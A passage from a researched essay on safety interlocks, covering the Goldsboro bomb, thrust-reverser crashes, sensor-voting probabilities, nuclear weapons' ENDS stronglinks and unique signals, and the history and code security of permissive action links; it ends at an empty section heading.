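Maggelet's argument is weaker for the first bomb. The 19 steps are what a crew would have done on purpose, but the break-up had already pulled the pin and released the bomb without any crew action. Of the two extra switches, one worked by air pressure and had closed during the fall. The other had stayed open only because the arm/safe switch passed it no current, so it added little protection. Maggelet accepts that a switch moved by mistake in about three dozen incidents. He replies that none of those bombs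 was ready to fire because the other steps had not taken place, but at Goldsboro those steps had taken place.

So "one switch away" is a fair count of the independent barriers that remained on the first bomb, but nobody knows how likely that switch was to move during a break-up.

Sandia had already designed a remedy, and modification kits were on their way to the Air Force when the bomber crashed. The Air Force then took this type of bomb off deployment until it had installed the kits. The modification removed the lanyards that let the crew pull the pins from the cockpit. According to the second Sandia analysis, these lanyards had pulled the pins when the bomber broke up.

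### Both errors in thrust reversers

The consequences of wrongly blocking a warhead have never been seen in a war. With thrust reversers, both wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing deployment have killed people.

On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767 bound for Vienna, was climbing out of Bangkok when the thrust reverser on its left engine deployed. The aircraft was at about 24,700 feet and Mach 0.78, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page on the accident, *Boeing 767-300ER*, explains that the redirected exhaust disrupted the airflow over the wing. The pilots lost control and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

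The 767 had a limit meant to prevent this. Opening a reverser took hydraulic pressure, which a valve normally blocked until the aircraft was on the ground. But if a sensor detected in flight that a reverser was not fully closed, an automatic function let the pressure in to push it shut. A second valve then determined whether the pressure closed the reverser or opened it. Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee found in its *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* that certain short circuits during automatic closing could briefly move the second valve to the "deploy" position. The committee could not identify a failed wire or part, so the cause remains unproven. If it was right about the mechanism, a function added for safety had made it possible to bypass the ground condition.

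Certification had also relied on the belief that a 767 could keep flying with a thrust reverser open, but the supporting flight tests took place at low speed with the engine idling. An engineer who thinks a wrongly permitted action is survivable will accept fewer barriers against it. Boeing later added another lock to the reverser.

The opposite error occurred at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in heavy rain. The crew expected wind shear and a crosswind, so they came in fast with the right wing slightly low, but by then the wind was behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

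The A320's computers let the reversers open only when both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight. The spoilers, panels that reduce the wing's lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, could deploy under the same condition or if the wheels were spinning at the equivalent of 72 knots. For nine seconds neither condition held, because the left wheels were still in the air and the right ones were probably sliding on a film of water. The pilots could not override the logic. Even after the left wheels came down, the wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, killing two of the 70 people on board.

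Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but they also said the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes. The A320's rule ran in software, but a hard-wired circuit with the same rule would have kept the reversers shut for just as long.

### Choosing the condition and the number of sensors

A condition that rarely occurs by accident may still be easy to fake. Many ride-on lawnmowers stop their blades when the driver leaves the seat. Nothing is likely to press on an empty seat by chance, but a bag of sand will do it. Launch acceleration is hard to produce by accident and hard to fake. Falling from an aircraft is a poor choice of condition because it can happen by accident, as it did at Goldsboro, so it needs a separate sign that someone intended the drop.

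Adding a second sensor reduces one error at the expense of the other. Suppose that each sensor wrongly permits an action with probability *p* and wrongly blocks it with probability *q*, and that the sensors fail independently. If two sensors must both agree, the chance of a wrongful permission falls to *p*², but the chance of a wrongful block rises to 2*q* − *q*². If either sensor is enough, the effects are reversed. With *p* and *q* both at 1 in 100, the results are:

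| Rule | Wrongful permission | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two sensors, either is enough | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |

The calculation that favors three sensors covers only faulty sensors. At Warsaw the left wheels were off the ground, so a third sensor on that leg would have given the same reading. The designers had treated weight on both legs as proof that the aircraft had landed, but on that runway the aircraft touched down nine seconds before both legs were carrying weight. The alternative condition for the spoilers was a sensible precaution, but the weather helped prevent that one from being met too.

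How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm a wrongful block does. If a radiotherapy machine refuses to fire, the patient can usually come back another day, so its designer can require every sensor to agree. Military commanders saw nuclear weapons differently. In a 1959 letter published by the National Security Archive, General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, wrote of "a point of balance" between safety and a weapon's reliability and reaction time. Rules for thrust reversers are even harder to set, because wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing them can kill, and the interlock must switch from blocking to allowing them within seconds of touchdown. Designers can set different conditions for each device, with the strictest for the one that would do the most harm in flight, as Airbus did with its reversers and spoilers. For a robot that may move at full speed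 only while its scanners detect nobody nearby, a wrongful block usually interrupts production for a few minutes, although frequent false stops give people a reason to switch the scanners off.

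## Staying safe in accidents nobody foresaw

A safety switch blocks a current only if the current has no other path. In a crash or a fire, insulation burns off, cables shift and metal melts, so electricity can reach parts that the designers never connected to it. American weapon designers at first tried to predict how a weapon would behave in each kind of accident. From the late 1960s they instead concentrated on making one small region of the weapon fail safely in almost any accident.

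### Predictions without a basis

In the 1950s, engineers kept firing signals away from critical parts by leaving air gaps in switches, spacing circuit paths widely and isolating the most important cables. Plummer and Greenwood describe how analysts then used fault trees and elaborate computer models to estimate the chance of an accidental detonation. Both were based on the assumptions that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon.

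Some of the assumptions had no technical basis. The designers were in effect relying on damage from the accident, such as melted solder and charred insulation, to keep the weapon safe. A short circuit might disable the weapon, but it might also cause further damage and make the weapon less predictable. The models also considered only one hazard at a time.

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing on ice at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana when it slid off the taxiway. Its landing gear struck a concrete manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reproduces the official account, which attributes the slide to the jet blast from the aircraft ahead, the ice, and the power the crew applied while turning. Parts of all five weapons burned, but the contamination stayed close to the crash. According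 to Wolfgang, the weapons went through extreme cold and intense heat in a single accident, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

The designers could have added ice followed by fire to their list, but the next accident would have been different. Donnell writes that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, possibly in the worst order. Those four hazards can occur in 24 different orders, and each can also vary in severity.

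In 2008, a maintenance crew checking a faulty sensor in a missile silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming discovered that there had been a fire five days earlier. Nobody had known about it, and the warhead was undamaged. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* lists an odd combination of contributing factors, including a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, a flammable shotgun case and a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables.

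Two bomber crashes in the 1960s made weapon safety a public issue. In January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In January 1968, another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four. The clean-up removed 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. The day after the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air.

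### The Walske criteria

By then, agencies were calculating safety in different ways. Weaver explains that some estimated the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened. Others multiplied this by the chance of an accident, which made the same weapon look safer. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set a common standard in a letter of 14 March 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by an expert panel, reprints it. Before a weapon receives its prearm signal (launch acceleration, for a missile warhead), the probability that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

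- 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per accident or exposure, in abnormal conditions

Abnormal conditions are those in which the military does not expect the weapon to remain fully reliable. The weapon may be ruined in these conditions, but it must not detonate.

A second Walske letter, in April 1968, covered the case where a weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash. In that case, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* now uses 4 pounds as the general threshold for a nuclear detonation, so the same threshold applies to all these limits.

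The one-in-a-million figure applies once an accident has happened, so the military cannot meet it by flying fewer bombers or driving trucks more carefully, although both would reduce the overall risk. The criteria refer to conditions described in each weapon's planning documents, which do not include unforeseen accidents. They also cover only malfunctions, so they do not limit what someone could do by sending a weapon the correct signals.

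Past accidents could not show whether a weapon met the standard. American weapons were in 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if all of them had been fair tests, that record would be statistically consistent with a chance of detonation as high as 9 per cent per accident. Many were not fair tests, because the early weapons had their nuclear material stored separately. Testing could not settle the question either because, as Wolfgang notes, directly demonstrating a one-in-a-million chance would take far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons.

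Sandia set up a safety group in 1968, and one of its engineers, Stan Spray, led a study of how weapons behave in accidents. The group burned and broke components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and joined circuits that should have stayed apart. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and an impact could force a switch closed. The engineers put the damaged hardware in a "burned board room", where they showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials.

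### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The approach that came out of this work is called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. Its aim, as Donnell defines it, is to keep any energy that could set off the weapon away from the critical parts until the weapon can no longer work. The definition mentions no particular accident. ENDS rests on three principles:

- **Isolation:** A barrier surrounds the parts essential for a detonation and keeps out electricity and other energy that could set them off. The space inside is called the exclusion region.
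- **Incompatibility:** The signal that opens a way through the barrier must be unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. Many of the older safety switches had failed this test because their motors ran on the same 28-volt supply as other aircraft equipment.
- **Inoperability:** No barrier can survive every accident, so at least one essential part must break permanently before the barrier does.

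A completely sealed barrier would make a weapon safe but unusable, so designers leave small openings in it and cover them with stronglink switches. A weaklink, often the capacitor that stores the charge for firing the detonators, must break before the stronglinks do.

Suppose a truck carrying a warhead crashes and brings down a power line, and then its fuel catches fire. Wolfgang uses a similar hypothetical accident. Donnell's slides for the 2011 paper give illustrative failure temperatures of 300°F (about 150°C) for the capacitor and 1,100°F (about 590°C) for the stronglink. An aircraft fuel fire can reach about 1,000°C, so it could eventually destroy both.

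| Temperature of the parts | Capacitor | Stronglinks | Why the warhead stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 150°C | Working | Working | The barrier and stronglinks keep out current from the power line |
| 150–590°C | Permanently ruined | Working | Current cannot get in, and the capacitor could not store it |
| Above 590°C | Permanently ruined | May have failed | Current may get in, but the capacitor cannot store it |

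If the stronglinks failed first, there would be a period when current could get through them, charge a working capacitor and fire the detonators. Wolfgang uses the term "thermal race" for which part fails first, and compares the stronglinks and capacitor to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The capacitor's failure also has to be permanent, or the warhead could become dangerous again as it cooled, with its stronglinks already damaged.

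A material's melting point is a much better basis for a prediction than the behavior of melted solder, because it is a basic physical property that engineers can measure in advance. They choose the capacitor's materials with this in mind.

This protection works only if the capacitor and the stronglink heat up together. A fire may burn on one side of a warhead, so designers try to put the two parts next to each other. They did not always manage this in the first generation of these devices, developed in the early 1970s. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have defeated the stronglink before the capacitor failed. A margin of 440°C is comfortable when the parts are adjacent, but it could disappear when they are far apart.

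ENDS greatly reduced what designers had to predict, but they still had to look for ways around the barrier. The cables to the detonators run from the firing unit into the part of the weapon that holds the explosive. Engineers thought of several accidents that could expose those cables and let current bypass the stronglinks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs warheads, responded with a stronglink at the detonator. It holds a small explosive pellet out of line, so a detonator that fires by accident cannot set off the main charge.

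ENDS does not stop a weapon's conventional explosive from going off and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares. Designers address that risk with explosives that are much harder to set off by accident and casings that contain molten plutonium during a fire.

### A signal that accidents are unlikely to produce

A stronglink opens when it receives its unique signal, typically a sequence of 24 events of two types, such as long and short electrical pulses. Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the process to going through a maze with a choice of two directions at every step and no way back. The stronglink typically stores the correct sequence in the shape of steel teeth. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong event locks it. Most stronglinks allow only one try, so no later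 signal can open or reset them.

If each event were equally likely to be type A or type B, an accident would have a 1 in 2²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of producing the right sequence. That figure is unreliable for real accidents because the way a cable is wired or a computer is programmed can make a damaged system produce one type far more often than the other.

A pattern of 23 As followed by one B would be a bad choice. A damaged circuit that produces an A with probability 23/24 would match it with probability (23/24)²³ × 1/24, or about 1 in 64. The designers avoid this by using 12 As and 12 Bs. A circuit that produces an A with probability *p* then has a *p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹² chance of a match. This chance is highest, at the same 1 in 17 million, when *p* is one half, so any bias towards A or B makes a match less likely.

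The designers also balance the four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) as evenly as they can, because a pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs could still just alternate between them, and a live wire swinging between two contacts could produce that. They allow no more than four events of the same type in a row, and they reject patterns that repeat or are symmetrical.

These rules cannot exclude every regularity, and Mueller and colleagues say the choice of 24 was partly engineering judgement. They allowed for hidden weaknesses that might make a match 100 to 1,000 times more likely, which would still leave a chance of about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 17,000. The target for the whole safety subsystem, including its hardware, was a chance of failure below 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

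A stronglink that can be reset needs a longer pattern because a fault could operate it repeatedly until the signals happened to match. One such device used a pattern of 47 events. Its designers assumed that an electrical fault might go uncorrected for 30 days, operating the switch as fast as possible the whole time.

The signal also has to travel one event at a time, and nothing between its source and the stronglink may store the pattern. If a computer on the aircraft held all 24 events, one fault might release the whole sequence. For tests and training, Mueller and colleagues recommend a different, repetitive pattern, in case a copy of the real one remains in the system. If designers follow these rules, they do not need to analyse how the cables and computers in between would behave in an accident, because those parts are very unlikely to produce the pattern whatever they do.

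The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. It protects against accidents, and keeping it secret would not make an accident less likely to reproduce it. Stopping a person who knows the pattern requires a secret code, such as the one that opens a permissive action link.

### Two stronglinks of different types

A weapon with ENDS has two stronglinks in series. Designers want each to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in an accident, which gives the pair less than a one-in-a-million chance of both failing if they fail independently. Two identical stronglinks might share a flaw that could let the same heat or impact defeat both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several safety layers at once. Designers try to prevent it by using different mechanisms with different patterns.

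One stronglink responds to human intent. According to the Department of Defense, a person has to enter its pattern, which cannot be stored in the weapon. The other stronglink responds to trajectory. Its pattern is often stored in a sensing system, which sends it only after detecting the expected flight. An accident like the one at Goldsboro could imitate a bomb's trajectory, but it would be very unlikely to supply the intent pattern as well.

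The two are less independent in practice than this description suggests. Plummer and Greenwood write that each stronglink should ideally have its own type of weaklink, but that a lack of space and suitable weaklinks sometimes prevents this. A sensing system that stores a pattern adds another part that has to behave predictably in an accident.

### How long it took to reach the stockpile

Sandia developed ENDS in 1972, and the first weapon to have it, the Air Force's B61-5 bomb, entered service in 1977. Most older weapons did not get it until later. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that the government had known of technical improvements since 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

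In 1990, according to the House Armed Services Committee, only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had ENDS. Among those without it, the committee's panel worried most about various older bombs and the W69, the warhead of the SRAM-A missile carried by bombers on alert. Since 1974, people had repeatedly warned of a fire during engine-start drills or of another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber. The defence secretary took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the problem became public.

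Some of the oldest weapons still in service in 1998 lacked unique-signal stronglinks and had no room for them in their firing systems. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all the modern weapons in the stockpile followed ENDS principles. The Department of Defense now states that all American warheads meet the safety criteria, although not every type has every available safety feature.

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US stockpile held about 3,700 warheads in February 2026. The Department of Energy is asking for money to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once in fiscal year 2027. One of the warheads in production is the W80-4. The National Nuclear Security Administration reported in October 2026, in *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile*, that it had finished all the W80-4 components planned for the year and aims to complete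 the first warhead by the end of fiscal year 2027.

Experts differ on how much confidence the criteria deserve. Weaver argues that a properly implemented ENDS design can guarantee the one-in-a-million standard in any accident. The panel that reported to the House Armed Services Committee considered it physically impossible to confirm such a figure for every contingency. The panel seems right about the figure, since nobody can test a weapon against every accident. Engineers can directly check the narrower claim that the capacitor will melt before the stronglink when the two are close together, so the evidence for it is much better.

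### A small region, and what it costs

Before ENDS, a safety analysis depended on how almost every wire and joint in a weapon would behave when damaged. ENDS lets most of the weapon behave unpredictably because safety depends on only a few parts inside or around one region. Donnell requires those parts to be passive, fail-safe and verifiable, and as few as possible. Manufacturers also control changes to these parts more strictly than changes to the rest of the weapon.

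The same approach could help with any system too complicated to analyse completely. The consultant who inspected the Therac-25's code could not vouch for the routines that shaped its beam, but an engineer can examine every connection in a small circuit that blocks the beam. The region must be truly separate, as the detonator cables showed, and must control every path to the harmful action.

ENDS also takes up space. Safer explosives, which complement it, show how much space can matter to a military customer. They provide only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional ones, so a warhead needs more of them. When the Navy was planning its Trident II missile in 1983, using them would have meant accepting a lower yield, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight, so the designers kept the conventional explosive.

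The cost of ENDS depends on whether it is designed into a new weapon or added to an old one. The 1990 panel called it "relatively simple and inexpensive", while Weaver describes the changes needed to retrofit it as drastic and expensive. Both descriptions can be right, because designers can leave room for stronglinks in a new weapon but may have to give an old one a smaller firing system to make them fit.

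The military's main objection was that weapons might become less reliable. This had been part of the Army's case against environmental sensors, since an extra switch could fail when someone gave a genuine order to fire. Stronglinks carry the same risk, and the single-try lock adds to it. If a faulty connection turns one A into a B while the crew is sending a genuine signal, the stronglink locks and the crew cannot try again.

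## Requiring a code that someone else holds

None of the devices described so far would have stopped a pilot from using a bomb already loaded on his aircraft. In November and December 1960, members of the congressional committee that oversaw America's nuclear weapons visited 15 weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They found allied aircraft on runways, loaded with American bombs and ready to take off within minutes.

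Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. In 2005 he told the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project about an American soldier of 18 or 19 who was guarding four of these aircraft with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots climbed in and started to leave, and it was obvious to Agnew that one rifleman was not an adequate safeguard. In another published version, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

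American law required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons until hostilities began. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that in practice this possession was "just a token custody on our part". He worried about spies and saboteurs, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government.

### From a coded switch to a presidential order

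Agnew already knew of a device that might help. According to Stevens, two Sandia engineers had briefed him earlier in 1960 on the switch their colleague Donald Wilkes had invented, which could stand in for an environmental sensor on demolition charges. Its code wasn't meant to be secret. Agnew realised that if it were secret, and someone away from the runway held it, the soldier with the rifle would matter much less. In the interview Agnew called the permissive action link (PAL) his own invention, but Stevens credits Wilkes with inventing the switch and Agnew with seeing what it could be used for.

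Agnew and Don Cotter of Sandia demonstrated a prototype to the committee. Agnew recalled that it "didn't work but we didn't tell them." In rehearsal, the green light had kept coming on when he said the red one would, so at the hearing he waited to see which light appeared and then explained what it meant.

Three high-level defence committees studied the idea in 1961 and 1962, and some of their studies recommended no new hardware. One preliminary report reached President Kennedy in October 1961 with a memorandum titled *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. It found the existing safeguards adequate against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure. The armed services objected to the device's original name, "Prescribed Action Link", and had it changed to "Permissive".

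Kennedy ordered the locks anyway. National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a supporting memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The memo lists four things a PAL might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

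1. stopping one mentally disturbed person
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle
4. keeping a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim at least partly. He expected the available equipment to deter unauthorised use by troops, but did not think it could fully achieve the fourth aim. For that, he wrote, a weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

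### What each type of lock added

Electrical switches did not fit every weapon at first, so the programme used mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. Public descriptions of the later types differ. For example, some list a five-digit code for Category A, and Category C may only be a later version of Category B. They do not include a Category E.

| Type | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each hold half of a 4-digit code |
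| Category A, for missiles | 4 digits | A coded electrical switch, which the crew worked with a portable unit |
| Category B, for bombs | Similar to A | Unlocking from the cockpit, relocking and changeable codes; later versions limited the number of tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code, with a limit on tries that disabled the bomb |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes for one weapon, including codes for training and for disabling it |
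| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code |

In an arrangement engineers call split knowledge, each person holds only part of the code. If one officer knows the first two digits and another knows the last two, neither can open the lock alone, and a thief has to find or coerce both.

Changing the code shuts out people who know it but should not, such as an officer who has moved to another post or anyone who overheard it during an exercise. If the code is fixed, the only way to shut them out is to replace the lock.

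Several codes in one weapon let a commander release some weapons and keep the rest locked. One transmission can unlock a whole group, and crews can practise with a training code that gives a realistic response but unlocks nothing.

### The odds of guessing

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the code was chosen at random, a thief who makes *k* different guesses has a *k* in 1,000,000 chance of finding it. If the lock allows five tries, the thief's chance is 1 in 200,000. With a 12-digit code, it falls to 1 in 200 billion.

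Without a limit on tries, a longer code only increases the time needed to guess it. At one guess every ten seconds, a person could try every four-digit code in about 28 hours and every six-digit code in about 116 days. Splitting a short code between officers also protects less than it seems to, because an officer who knows two of the four digits has only 100 possibilities left and could try them all in less than 17 minutes.

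All of this depends on the code being random. If someone uses a date as the code, with two digits each for the day, month and year, there are only about 36,500 possibilities. A thief who suspects this has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of guessing the code in five tries.

The limit on tries, which is useful if a bomb is stolen, can also deprive a commander under attack of a weapon. A frightened crew could use up its tries by mistyping a genuine code, or a saboteur who doesn't know the code could enter wrong numbers on purpose.

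### Why designers feared bypassing more

Guessing was the easier problem because designers could require longer codes and allow fewer tries. Neither measure helps against someone who ignores the code and tampers with the weapon itself. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin spent years collecting public information about these locks. His paper *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) quotes a weapon designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

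Bellovin writes that the first PALs could be bypassed, though with difficulty, and that some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. The manuals were also a weakness. In 1961, Stevens noticed that the books and training courses for military crews explained weapon circuits in extreme detail, and he added an appendix to a safety report giving the number of copies of the books due to go out.

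Starting in 1961, scientists at Lawrence Livermore tried to make the weapon ruin itself if anyone interfered with its lock, because nobody could build an indestructible lock. Sandia took over the work in 1963. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables a weapon with this protection until the factory rebuilds it. Having plenty of time therefore helps a thief much less, because the thief cannot repeat a failed attempt on the same weapon.

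Bellovin draws two principles from the published record. The vital secret should not be inside the lock, because someone who captured one lock could take it apart and learn how to open others. The lock should also block a path that every use of the weapon must take: "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it." The second principle is similar to the reasoning behind the exclusion region in modern warheads.

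Sandia also paid people to attack its own designs, a practice it called "blackhatting". According to Stevens, engineers delivered a prototype of the first PAL switch to the National Security Agency, whose codebreakers tried for about two weeks to work out its code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied and found a way to work out the code.

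Stevens suggests that knowing this kind of switch intimately may have mattered more than independence, although outsiders are supposed to make better testers because they have no stake in the design. One case cannot settle that, but it shows that a failed attack proves little about a lock's security, even when expert codebreakers make it. When Sandia moved on to more advanced systems, its testers also had the difficulty that nobody had defined which threats the locks had to withstand.

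Opinions still differ on how secure the best locks are. Bellovin, who never had a security clearance, concluded that the newest type does not appear possible to bypass. Agnew said in 2005 that people with long enough access to a weapon can get around any such device. But he added, "It's not as if you grab it and run with it." In his view, a PAL mainly gives the owner time to recover the weapon, so its value depends on how quickly the owner notices the theft.

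### The unlocking code and the order

The defence publication War on the Rocks distinguishes two kinds of code used to control nuclear weapons. An authentication code proves that the person giving an order is entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. A person can therefore have the legal authority to use a weapon without the physical ability to do so, or the ability without the authority.

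According to Bellovin, the card an American president carries and the briefcase known as the "football" both contain authorisation codes, but neither contains PAL codes. President Carter's card once went to the cleaners with his clothes, and the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Anyone who found either card might have tried to impersonate the president, but could not have used it to unlock a bomb.

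Unlocking a weapon does not fire it. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a Minuteman III missile to cocking a pistol. Both members of the launch crew must then take part in a separate step, called a launch vote.

A crew without the code cannot fire, even with a valid order, but once it has the code, only discipline and the other safeguards prevent it from firing without an order. The protection therefore depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out in his memo that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. Giving that officer the code would restore the readiness the weapons had before PALs, along with much of the old risk.

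### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said that the code for enabling Minuteman missiles was 00000000 until 1977. His claim is about equipment in the underground launch centres, though people often describe it as being about a PAL inside the warhead.

After press reports in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had ever been 00000000. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Pentagon's answer that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

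Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 Air Force technical manual, which states that under normal conditions the eight code switches on the launch panel "will be set at 00000000". The manual alone would not prove his case, since a crew might have dialled in a different number in wartime, but he reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering one. The crew only had to turn a switch beside the zeros. The checklist in the March 1978 manual includes a step for entering a code.

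Blair's best evidence is the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977. It describes a project to let one crew member sleep on duty, which had been against the rules, though Blair says crews did it all along. To make this safe, the command had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. From then on the code would arrive with the order to launch.

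The denial may still be literally true. The 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that the panel released when the crew turned the switch, so the zeros might have been a switch setting rather than the code itself. This would make no difference to security, because Blair appears to be right that the crew had everything needed to enable the missiles before 1977.

The US government had considered locks for Minuteman missiles long before. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility report was ready.

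### Military resistance and slow deployment

Agnew remembered that the armed services objected because they felt civilians did not trust them, and that they asked what would happen if the code never came. He answered that crews were not supposed to go without the code, and that an order to go would have to reach them anyway. Wiesner also argued that any channel able to carry the order could carry the code.

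That is a good answer as long as the communication channels work. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. He did not want American troops to find their weapons "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters". His concern was reasonable, since the committee had visited a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

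Agnew's answer also depends on the order always coming from far away. Bellovin notes that presidents had delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons, in case an attack killed the national leadership. A commander authorized to act alone also needs the code.

Wiesner had told Kennedy that such simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable. The batteries and battery chargers for the PALs later began to fail, and Sandia engineers had to help the troops sort out the problems. Stevens writes that some military people resented the programme long afterwards because they believed civilians had forced it on them.

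Other officers saw an advantage in PALs. Major General John Stevenson of the Air Force told Agnew that he had to keep his weapons under lock and key without PALs, and that having them would let him spread his forces out and not worry that somebody would use a bomb without permission. Bellovin thinks this won the generals over, because they could place weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

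The committee that had pushed for the locks thought Kennedy's order went too far. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships, where no ally could reach them and a missing code might cause delay.

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of almost everything else, and early estimates predicted that the work would be finished by August 1964. Yet Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, when the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American bombs. In 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

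Most naval weapons had no PAL in use at sea, because a ship is hard to capture and has no foreign custodians on board. Communicating with a submarine by radio is also difficult. Bellovin says one radio system for submerged submarines sent one bit a minute. At that speed, a 12-digit code, which contains about 40 bits, would take some 40 minutes to send, not counting the order itself. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and much of the crew, although by 1997 it had added a control system to its submarine missiles.

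### Always and never

Lemnitzer and Holifield were arguing about the two demands that a state makes of a nuclear weapon, that it always work when ordered and that it never work otherwise. A PAL helps meet the second demand. Each decision about its code helps meet one demand and usually makes the other harder to meet.

A hypothetical example can help show how many headquarters should hold the code. In it, each headquarters has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack and reaching the crews, and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the code, and these events are independent.

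| Who holds the code | Crews can get it | Thieves can get it |
|---|---|---|
| One headquarters | 50% | 1% |
| Five headquarters, each with the whole code | 97% | 4.9% |
| Five headquarters, any two needed together | 81% | 0.1% |

Giving the whole code to five headquarters nearly solves the problem of losing it in an attack, but makes the problem of a spy stealing it five times worse. Requiring any two of the five to release the code improves on a single headquarters in both respects. Bellovin mentions that cryptographers have many methods for sharing control like this. The gain depends heavily on the headquarters being independent of each other. The extra ones add little if one attack destroys all five or one spy reads all their messages.

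Sandia kept PALs separate from the devices that prevent accidents, partly because the two should operate at different times. Stevens explains that a PAL, unlike a safety switch, should operate as soon as practical after a genuine authorisation, so that the weapon is ready.

These aims conflicted in the B61-5 bomb. One of its stronglinks needed a unique signal from the crew, but the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried the bomb in Europe could not send it in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to give the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the stronglink at loading, so the bombs stood on alert without one of their two main protections against accidental detonation.

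### What the code cannot decide

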